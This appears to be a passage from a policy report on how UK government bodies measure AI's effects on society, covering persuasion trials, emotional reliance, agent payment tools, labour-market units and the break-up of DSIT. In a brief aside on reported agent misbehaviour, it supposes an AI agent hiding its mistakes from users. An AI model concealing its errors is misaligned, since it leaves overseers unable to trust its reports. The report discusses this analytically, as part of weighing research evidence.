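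Fraud would stay near the top under this approach, but a study of how banks check unusual payments might be worth more than another test of whether models refuse harmful requests, because criminals can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Loss of control and labour market risks would rank higher than they do under AISI's rule. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage, such as a disruption to employment severe enough to make society unstable, may become permanent if nobody acts early.

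They still rely on evidence. They want society to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, and measure whether the responses work. Society would start looking for responses to a threat once there was enough evidence for it. Gradual disempowerment would therefore get onto the list sooner than under AISI's rule, but work on it could stall because the same measurements are missing.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) starts from the condition of a particular country and groups indicators for each risk under three headings. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose the country to harm, coping capacity covers its ability to respond and recover straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers its longer-term measures to reduce the risk. For cyberattacks, the indicators could include how much the country relies on digital services, how quickly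 organisations install security updates, and how many cybersecurity specialists are in training. One of the four authors, Rebecca Anselmetti, worked at AISI, though the paper gives only the authors' own views.

This approach would give the highest priority to the risks a country is least prepared for. For example, a country's banks might delay suspicious payments and refund most fraud victims, while its hospitals have no plan for losing their AI software. AISI's rule might still put fraud first because fraud is easier to track, but an assessment of the country's capacity would put the hospital risk first. Such assessments could also give two countries different priorities even if their people used the same models.

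Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found several weaknesses, including in stockpiles for health emergencies and in the cybersecurity workforce. But they gave no overall scores, partly because they had no agreed ideal or comparable results from other countries to show how much resilience is enough. Much of the data was out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index with sufficiently detailed figures. They suggest measuring the supply of cybersecurity professionals partly by the number of people in the country who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These users are easy to count, but many have no security experience.

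The framework also could not yet be used to assess most of AISI's priorities. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding over-reliance, emotional dependence and AI failures in financial markets later. They considered loss of control but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. Although the framework was designed to look at society as a whole, it met the same obstacle as AISI's feasibility condition.

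Gandhi and colleagues discuss who should choose the risks more openly than AISI does. Choosing between fraud and emotional dependence, for example, means comparing very different kinds of harm, and they want the affected communities to take part. AISI's agenda refers to consulting experts and following government priorities. Public consultation might have kept consent among the criteria, though it would not make untrackable risks trackable.

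### Leaving out the "diffuse" effects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a further limit on its scope on 18 December 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. AISI explained that it looked for effects on society "closely coupled with capability progress" and left out the "more diffuse" effects on the economy and the environment. The chapter on society covered political information and persuasion, emotional dependence, and critical infrastructure. AISI had treated employment as a risk to model in May and a subject to monitor in July, but left it out of the report.

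Vallance (2025), in the BBC's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, pointed out that AISI had not considered whether AI would cause unemployment in the short term or examined the environmental impact of the computers that advanced models need. He added that some people, whom he did not name, see both as imminent and serious threats to society.

AISI's reason was that its research combines tests of what models can do with analysis of real-world risks. AISI can give volunteers a more persuasive model and see whether more of them change their minds. It can't run a similar experiment on national employment, which also depends on interest rates, consumer demand and government policy. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often causes harm much less directly than smoking causes disease. Other public bodies already had the employment data, and in 2026 the Treasury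 and AISI's parent department launched an institute to study AI's economic effects. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a picture of what frontier systems can and cannot do, a narrower subject than their effect on society.

This is fairly convincing for the environment. AI's electricity and water use depends on how many computers companies run, how efficient those computers are and where their power comes from. Testing a model's abilities reveals little about any of these.

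This reasoning is less convincing for employment, because which work AI can take over depends directly on what it can do. One of the report's main findings is that by mid-2025 models completed more than 40% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI treats this as evidence about autonomy and security, but the same figure would also be useful for forecasting demand for junior programmers. Emotional dependence, which AISI did include, may be less closely tied to capability, since people can become attached to a fairly simple chatbot.

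Effects on employment are therefore "diffuse" more in being hard to trace than in how they begin. AISI could have kept to its strengths by reporting which of a programmer's or an accountant's weekly tasks a model could now do, and left statisticians to find out whether employers were hiring fewer people for those jobs.

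## 2025 and 2026: what the government studies measured

AISI could measure the effects it kept in scope by running experiments on volunteers or monitoring public websites. In 2025 and 2026, its researchers published large trials of political persuasion, surveys of chatbot use, a count of the tools developers publish for AI agents, and a pilot study of workplace productivity. Nearly all of this research measured how AI affects individuals or what developers have built. The studies mostly lack the evidence needed to infer effects on a whole society.

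### Persuasion by chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, announced the paper's publication in the journal *Science* on 4 December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The model argued for a position chosen in advance on one of 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation, so the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards measures the conversation's effect.

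The AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points in conversations of about nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but training done after the initial training mattered more. Ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later training. The team also had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least twelve replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training the small model took less than a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact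 capabilities, so a regulator that examined only models above that threshold would miss it.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could, but they also made more mistakes. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims.

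Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, but adding one more claim would not necessarily add 0.3 points. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of assigning someone to a kind of conversation, which is not the same as the effect of what they then discuss. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll will have very different conversations with a chatbot that has the same instructions. In the persuasion experiments, differences between participants should average out, but an instruction that produces more claims also changes the length and tone of the conversation.

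### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four further experiments, which compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 typed conversations. In three, participants discussed British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the questions and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in most groups could win £1,000.

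| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when measured the same way before and after coaching, a bigger change than the table suggests. The debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

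The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the team made it write about as much as a debater and wait about as long. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of text it produces, so it may not carry over to speech, where nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. In February 2026, AISI began a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, to study the security and social effects of voice systems.

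In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. The canvassers usually work in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. If listeners can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

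The effects faded, though. In September 2026 the team asked participants from the three policy experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect in this group had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

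### What voters look up

The persuasion experiments used AI instructed to persuade, but people who consult a chatbot about politics usually want information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether biased or invented answers were misleading voters, which its *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes as a common fear with little evidence behind it. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in the UK and ran randomised trials with 2,858 for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In the survey, 32% of chatbot users said they had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI calculates that this is 13% of eligible voters.

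In the trials, some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots generally leave voters worse informed than search engines do. AISI acknowledges that other studies have found otherwise and that the question remains open.

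An average can also hide the shared errors that matter most for systemic risk. For example, everyone who asks one chatbot about a breaking story might get the same wrong answer. A trial on a few established political issues is unlikely to detect such errors.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines several collections of real conversations and defines politics broadly, including taxes, courts and state services. Looking up information, writing, and working on documents made up 89.5% of user requests. Long policy arguments like those in the persuasion experiments are therefore probably a small part of political AI use. For someone who asks for help with an official form, over-reliance on AI is a greater risk than propaganda.

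### From one person to an electorate

The 2026 persuasion experiments show how much an effect on individuals can differ from an effect on society. The table applies the measured effects to a hypothetical campaign that uses an equally persuasive AI, with invented figures for how many voters each side reaches.

| Situation | Shift in average opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Every voter has one conversation and gives an opinion immediately | 12.9 |
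| Every voter has one conversation and gives an opinion five to ten months later | 1.9 |
| Only 5% of voters have the conversation | about 0.1 |
| The opposing campaign also reaches 4% of voters with an equally good AI | about 0.02 |

The figures of 12.9 and 1.9 apply to an electorate only if voters respond like paid volunteers. The smaller figures depend on exposure and counter-influence, which the experiments did not measure. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure usually varies far more between pieces of digital content than persuasiveness does. A less persuasive message can therefore have a larger total effect if it reaches many more people.

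Someone who talks to the same assistant every week might be persuaded a little more each time, before the previous effect has faded, or might not be persuaded any further after the second conversation. People who change their minds may also persuade their friends, and parties may adopt positions that seem to be gaining support, which could make the effect larger. None of these experiments followed people for repeated conversations or tracked their influence on others, so the final figure in the table could be too high or much too low.

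A small shift in opinion can decide a close election but would be very hard to detect. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by about 25 points, a survey would need nearly a million people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points. Asking the same people before and after would reduce this number, though it would probably still be large. A government could therefore find no effect on public opinion without being able to rule out one large enough to matter.

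A trial on individuals would miss another possible effect. If both campaigns use models from the same company, their efforts may cancel out, but the company can still decide which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to give the suppliers of AI more influence even when every user has equal access. To study this effect, researchers would have to compare what the main models refuse to argue and find out how many people use each one.

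### What would close the gap

The most direct way to learn about the effects of repetition would be a panel study, which follows the same people for months or years. Researchers could record which AI systems people use and for how long, and ask at intervals about their opinions, skills or wellbeing. The September follow-up was a modest panel study, but it tracked the effect of conversations the team had set up rather than people's ordinary use. The main problem with panels is that people choose how much AI they use. If heavy users become lonelier, loneliness may have led them to use AI heavily.

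A staged roll-out deals better with that problem. A company or public service that plans to introduce an AI system everywhere can choose at random which areas get it first, and researchers can compare those areas with the ones still waiting. Because whole communities get the system together, the comparison captures some of the influence that neighbours and colleagues have on each other. But people also talk to others outside their area, which makes the system's effect look smaller than it is. Governments could run such roll-outs in their own services without asking anyone's permission, although a minister who has announced a national launch may not want to delay it in some areas.

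Simulation can combine what researchers have measured with assumptions about the rest to show which missing facts matter most, though it can't supply those facts. In the campaign example, raising the share of voters reached from 5% to 50% makes the effect ten times as large, while doubling the AI's persuasiveness only doubles it. A funder could reasonably conclude that the next study should measure what share of voters the AI reaches.

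Incident data are better than any of these for studying rare harms. If a conversation leads to serious harm once in a million times, the 18,978 conversations in the 2026 experiments would very probably include no cases. Reports from users, hospitals, police or companies could reveal the pattern. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need the total number of conversations, which usually only the companies know.

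### Emotional reliance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also surveyed 2,028 people whose characteristics matched the UK census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4% daily. The 33% is given as "over a third" in the report's opening summary, which is a slight overstatement.

The survey shows that this use is common, but not whether it is harmful or whether people depend on it. About 80 respondents were daily users, too few to compare by age or loneliness.

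To study dependence more directly, AISI analysed posts in a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service that lets people talk to invented characters, when the service stopped working. The forum has about 2.5 million users and normally receives about 33 posts an hour. During one outage, it received around a thousand an hour. Many people described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some said they had lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

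An outage makes a good natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens. But an outage at a popular online game would also fill its forum with complaints, so AISI would need to compare other services to tell how much of the surge was specific to AI companions. A thousand posts an hour is also very few for a forum of that size. Those who post are unlikely to be typical, and some may have been joking. The posts show that some users experience something they call withdrawal, but not how many.

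AISI also ran large randomised trials with UK participants, but its report gives no results from them. Trials of longer use could separate the effects of an AI companion from those of the loneliness that leads some people to it, which the survey and the posts cannot do. For example, researchers could give some people a companion for several weeks, withdraw it, and then check whether their mood and contact with friends differ from those of people who never had one.

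The systemic risk is that many people could lose their support at the same moment. If the survey's 4% is right, about two million UK adults use AI for support every day. Most would probably be fine during an outage, but the others might all turn at once to helplines and friends, who are used to people needing them at different times. Nobody yet knows how many of the two million use the same service, or how many have nobody else to talk to.

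### Counting what agents can do

AISI counted AI agents' tools to study how businesses use the agents, which experiments with volunteers can't show. An agent can send an email or transfer money only if it has a tool for doing so. Many of these tools come in MCP servers, which are published connectors built to an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. One server might offer tools for reading a calendar and adding events to it.

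Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of such connectors, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024, when the standard appeared, to February 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into those that read information, those that help an agent reason, and those that act by changing something outside the agent.

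People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, and 72% of the time on whether a server gives access to an open-ended environment, such as the web, or a narrow one, such as a single company's database. Much of the agreement on the second question could have arisen by chance.

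Of the published tools, 36% can act and 51% only read. But many published tools have hardly any users, so Stein also weighted them by download counts, which were available for about a fifth of the servers. By this measure, tools that can act rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the research, gives the starting point as 24%, which hardly changes the trend. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

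The weighting rests on the bold assumption that each download of a server means one use of every tool on it. If a browser connector has fifteen tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each download counts as 75% action, even if the agent only reads. Downloads also count installations, so a programmer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may be counted many times, while a company that hosts its own copy may not be counted at all. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what businesses use every day.

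Tools for software and other IT work made up 67% of the tools, and servers for that work received 90% of the downloads, so the data contain little information about hospitals, schools or power companies. The growth of general tools will make the method even less informative, because a browser tool looks the same whether an agent is booking a train or filing a tax return. The tools also don't show how closely people supervise an agent. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of respondents who had deployed agents limited them to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

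Public tools can still give early warning. A programmer published a Google Calendar connector in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator who saw similar connectors for ordering medicines would have some time to ask questions before their use became common. But one example doesn't show how reliable such warnings are, and many published connectors probably never become widely used.

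### Payments, fraud and misbehaviour

For its 2025 trends report, AISI classified more than 1,000 finance-focused MCP servers by how much they let an agent do on its own. Between December 2024 and July 2025, servers that let agents carry out transactions made up a growing share of new releases, with the sharpest rise in the final month of that period. AISI did not check whether the servers did what their publishers claimed.

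Stein's later count, which covers any server with a tool for making payments, rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new servers were for cryptocurrency, where mistaken payments are often impossible to reverse. The Bank of England, which had a clear use for the results, worked with AISI on the project. Stein suggests that regulators could use such counts to decide which firms to interview and whose usage data to request.

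The systemic danger would be something like a bank run, in which many AI agents withdraw money at once because they rely on the same model and react to the same news. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. A count of payment tools shows that agents could move money, but not how much they move or whether they behave alike. Stein proposes that regulators track agents' share of all transactions, how much those transactions cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and how closely agents' decisions match. Regulators would also need to work out the level at which a failure starts to spread. Payment companies and banks have the records needed for this work.

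AISI's earlier fraud tests checked whether models would answer single harmful requests. In early 2026 it published a framework for measuring how much text-based models can help in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. These scenarios are closer to real crime because a fraudster usually needs help at several points. If AISI repeats them with each new model, it can also see whether safeguards are keeping pace. But the framework does not measure the losses from these crimes.

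AISI also funded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to count cases of agents misbehaving that people had reported online. These reports are a useful check on laboratory tests because they come from real use, but it is hard to infer a trend from them. If the number of reports doubles in six months, agents may be misbehaving more often, or twice as many people may be using them. A newspaper story about one bad case may also prompt others to post theirs. And if an agent hides its mistakes well, nobody reports them.

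### Public traces and company records

Forum posts and downloads are indirect evidence of what AI companies can see directly. A company can count conversations, measure how long they last, and tell whether an agent used its payment tool. Researchers work with public data because they can collect it without needing permission, publish it, and let others check the results. Companies also have reasons to be careful with their records, which contain customers' private conversations and commercial secrets.

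Some companies publish summaries of these records. Stein compared several with his own count and found large differences. The table shows the share of activity that corresponds to two groups of occupations.

| Source and period | Computing and mathematics | Office and administration |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot, January to September 2024 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | 36.6% | 7.9% |
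| Anthropic's Claude chatbot, November 2025 | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Anthropic's service for developers, November 2025 | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| Perplexity's Comet browser agent, July to October 2025 | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Public agent tools by downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 | 92.0% | 1.1% |

Company data show people using AI for work outside software development, which barely appears in data on public tools. For example, office work accounts for about 15% of the activity on Anthropic's developer service but only about 1% of tool downloads.

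The company figures also have problems. Some count conversations and others count queries, and Microsoft's method spreads general activities over many occupations, which makes its programming share look smaller. Each company also decides what to publish and when. None of the summaries in Stein's comparison gives the share of use in which an AI acts instead of reading. Stein's own study adds this figure. The summaries also treat each company separately, so they can't show that one hospital depends on three products containing the same model, or that one person uses several chatbots in an evening.

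On 5 May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on societal resilience research. Including societal resilience is useful because Microsoft sells AI to offices and public services as well as to individuals. Microsoft could help AISI study ordinary use on a larger scale than any survey can, if it agrees to share suitable records or run analyses that AISI designs. The AI Economics Institute, which the UK government launched in 2026, has made its own agreements with companies.

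The agreement is voluntary, so Microsoft can decline a request that might embarrass it. AISI could reduce this problem by agreeing with Microsoft on the questions and a publication date before either side sees the answers. A good first question would be what users do during an outage. Microsoft could count how many people repeatedly try to log in, how many organisations abandon a task, and how many come back the next day.

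## 2026: how UK departments divide the work on AI's effects on society

Before AISI existed, the UK government planned to track AI's risks to the country in one place. Its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation proposed a central team that would keep a risk register for the whole economy and look for risks in the gaps between regulators' remits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later created this team as the Central AI Risk Function.

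A shared register could reveal a risk of correlated failures that separate inspections miss, for example if the health and transport departments both recorded that their services relied on the same model. This only works if departments contribute to it and describe their software in enough detail.

There is little public evidence of the team's work. DSIT (2025) paid Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, £49,780 for a seven-week study, ending in April 2025, on restructuring an AI risk register. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, the Government Digital Service encourages departments to log their AI risks centrally and share the logs with the team. The logs are meant to help the team decide which risks need closer study of their causes and remedies.

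It is unclear whether the team still exists. The toolkit places it in DSIT, which the government broke up in July 2026, and the government did not mention the team when it announced where DSIT's work would go. The team may have moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI strategy. The government does not appear to have published the register or explained what happened to it.

### A unit for AI and work

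AISI left employment out of its December 2025 trends report because it considered the effects too "diffuse". On 28 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which would monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labour market and advise on when new policies were needed (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). The unit belonged to DSIT but was to lead on the subject across government. DSIT announced it jointly with Skills England, the government's skills agency.

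A panel from industry, universities, civil society and trade unions would advise the unit. One member was Mike Clancy, head of Prospect, a union for specialists and professionals. He warned that cutting junior jobs now could leave employers short of experienced staff later.

The idea came partly from the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of automation and work led by the economist Christopher Pissarides. In January 2025 it recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government, because the effects of automation concern several departments. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), which hosted the review, presents the unit in *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) as a step from research to "government machinery". IFOW has an interest in this account, since the review's former programme director sits on the unit's panel and IFOW helped AISI design a study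 for the unit. Contrary to the review's recommendation, the government put the unit in a single department.

AISI housed the unit's research arm. In the House of Lords, one peer asked whether an institute founded to study frontier AI safety had the expertise and staff to assess risks like these. The minister answered that AISI was "well placed to work with this unit", according to the record on Westminster Brief, but gave no details of its staff or budget for the work. Another peer cited estimates of net job losses of around 8% and worried that the government had not tested a scenario in which AI removes jobs much faster than it creates them. The minister had said the government was planning for all possible outcomes, but did not describe any such test.

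### What the unit could not yet know

The unit published its first evidence review, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), the day it launched. The unit found good evidence that AI speeds up particular tasks, much less evidence that it makes whole firms more productive, and no clear answer on how it affects jobs.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or help with, compared with about 60% in the United States. AI is more likely to help roughly half of these UK workers, and more likely to take over some of the work of the rest. But researchers have done little to check such estimates of exposure to AI against what later happens to jobs. Only around one in five firms used AI or planned to, and in the firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it.

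Some of the studies the unit reviewed suggest that AI is reducing hiring. McKinsey found that UK job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in highly exposed occupations, and by 21% in less exposed ones. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming in the UK fell by 44% in one year. Another study of UK adverts found a clear decline in exposed occupations that began about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months.

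The unit gives two reasons for not yet blaming AI. First, an occupation counts as exposed if AI could do its tasks, whether or not any employer uses AI for them. Second, exposed occupations are common in finance and professional services, which suffer more than most sectors when interest rates rise. Rates began rising before ChatGPT existed, so the gap between McKinsey's two figures could come from AI, interest rates or both. A Danish study based on detailed records on individual workers found no measurable effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI intensively every day.

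This left the unit unable to tell whether AI adoption was reducing employment or pay, which occupations and groups were most at risk, or how the tasks within a job were changing. It also could not tell how many new jobs AI was creating or how fast workers could move into them. The position had hardly changed four months later, when Kate Dearden, a business minister, told Parliament on 5 June that there was "limited conclusive evidence AI is reducing employment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, 2026).

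The unit planned to monitor six groups of indicators, including what AI can do, how many firms use it, and changes in wages and the tax base. Frequent updates matter because some of the evidence goes out of date quickly. The unit reported that the length and complexity of tasks AI agents can complete were doubling about every seven months, a figure from the American research organisation METR. The next day, METR published a new estimate of 89 days for the doubling time since 2024. The unit promised updates only "subject to agreement across government", so another department could delay them.

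### A trial of AI at work

On 2 February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a pilot study it ran with the unit. According to AISI's *AI and the future of work* (2026), the researchers wanted to measure how much AI helps people with activities common to many jobs. They took four such activities from O*NET, the US labour department's catalogue of occupations, and wrote a task for each that needed no specialist knowledge.

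The researchers recruited 500 people online and assigned the tasks at random. One group had access to a leading language model from early 2025, and a control group did not. A second AI system graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades. The table shows how the group with AI compared with the control group. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Activity | Score | Time taken | Points per minute |
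|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | +23% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Organising and planning work | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Explaining information to others | Unclear | −42% | +102% |
| All four together | +25% | Unclear | +61% |

The AI Security Institute attributes the difference between tasks to the kind of answer each required. The planning task asked for an open-ended strategic proposal, while the other three had more definite answers, which current models handle better. This explanation is plausible, but the sample was too small to establish it. If each person did one task, only about 60 people did each task with AI and about 60 did it without.

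The overall gain of 25% is higher than either of the two clear gains on individual tasks, so at least one of the two tasks marked "unclear" for score must have shown a larger estimated gain that was too uncertain to count. If that was the planning task, AI may have helped with it considerably. A 25% higher score and 61% more points per minute also imply that people with AI took roughly 22% less time. The pilot's estimate of the time saved was imprecise, but that does not mean AI saved no time.

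All four activities occur in each of the UK's 412 occupational groups, so AISI hopes an expanded set of tasks will support estimates for the whole economy. It also plans to test how well AI agents do the tasks with little human help.

Even a much larger trial of this kind can't predict job losses. If each accountant at a firm can do 25% more work in a day, the firm could serve the same clients with 20% fewer accountants, or keep them all and take on 25% more clients. The choice depends on how many new clients there are and what they will pay. AISI can measure the productivity gain in an experiment, but finding out how firms respond requires payroll and sales data.

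### The AI Economics Institute

The government gave that broader task to the AI Economics Institute, which it launched on 8 June 2026 as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT. The institute took over the Future of Work Unit and its programme less than five months after the unit launched. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) names Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, as chair. A director and a chief economist would run the institute, advised by a board drawn from universities, business and labour market bodies.

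The institute's research programme has two parts. The first is to find out what is happening by combining official statistics, surveys, tax records and companies' data on AI use. The second is to model what might happen next, with help from AISI, the Bank of England and the Government Office for Science. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute's prospectus, lists questions about which firms adopt AI, how gains reach workers, whether profits concentrate in fewer companies, and how the UK depends on computing power, energy, skilled people and supply chains from abroad. The models are meant to cover different speeds of adoption and different ways the economy might adjust, so they could include the scenario of rapid job losses that the peer asked about.

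One of the questions is how AI changes the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. The new institute's ordinary economic research may therefore produce one of the measurements missing from the study of gradual disempowerment.

When the institute began, more than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, had agreed to share information with it on how they use AI at work. The institute also inherited the unit's data partnership with LinkedIn. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to share insights about AI use across the UK economy, and the government planned to set up a working group with them by the end of June.

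The joint statement does not commit any company to provide particular records. A company could satisfy its wording, "building on data and analysis already published by labs", by explaining its existing reports. An AI company can see which tasks its customers give to a model, but it seldom knows whether those customers then dismissed anyone. The most useful step would be to link companies' records of AI use to the payroll data that employers send to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, instead of relying on exposure scores. The government has so far promised only that the institute will "explore" with HMRC and the Office for National Statistics which data they could make available.

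The institute is somewhat independent of ministers because it does not set policy and has an outside chair. But it belongs to the departments it advises, policy questions shape its research agenda, and it will publish only "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate". Under this rule, if the institute found that a government scheme to encourage AI adoption was reducing graduate hiring, officials could use the finding privately and the public might never see it.

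### The Taskforce and the break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Six weeks after the institute's launch, he broke up DSIT, one of its two parent departments. He also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet.

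According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads on the use of AI in public services. It is mainly a delivery body, modelled on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and its published remit does not include research on harm to society. But responsibility for AISI moved to the same part of government, the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), which gives AISI's findings a direct route into the Taskforce.

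The table shows where the main responsibilities went, based on the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* and a later letter to Parliament.

| Work | Responsible since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in public services | Cabinet Office and the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
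| Online safety, misinformation and the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI Economics Institute | Treasury, with the owner of DSIT's half unconfirmed |
| Central AI Risk Function | Unconfirmed |

The government did not mention the AI Economics Institute when it announced the changes, so the Institute's relation to the Taskforce is also unclear. Their work overlaps because a strategy for spreading AI through the economy depends on evidence about how AI affects jobs. The new government also created a Minister for the Future of Work, as the Pissarides Review had recommended.

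The transfers took months. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to three ministers to ask which department now held which teams. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that thousands of civil servants were waiting for the same answer. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the government told the committee in September that it had not yet settled which departments would take a few policy areas, but that it expected to finish by the end of the month.

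In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop argues that breaking up DSIT was a mistake. DSIT could consider AI together with other technology and with the government's own digital services, and it had just recovered from its previous reorganisation. Now the AI minister works across two departments, and the Government Digital Service is in neither. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, mostly in lost productivity, new computer systems and pay adjustments. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer and member of the House of Lords, told peers that a reorganisation takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported.

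Onwurah saw some merit in spreading technology policy across government, since AI affects every department's work, but she worried that nobody would be accountable for its parts. The committee had already found that moving the Government Digital Service in 2024 caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

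### Job losses and AI-generated child abuse imagery

How well the new arrangement works depends on the subject. Job losses and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse both involve many public bodies, but the two subjects differ greatly in which bodies hold the evidence and the powers to act.

| | Job losses | AI-generated child abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | AI Economics Institute, Office for National Statistics, HMRC, and AISI on what models can do | Police, the Internet Watch Foundation, and AISI on models and safeguards |
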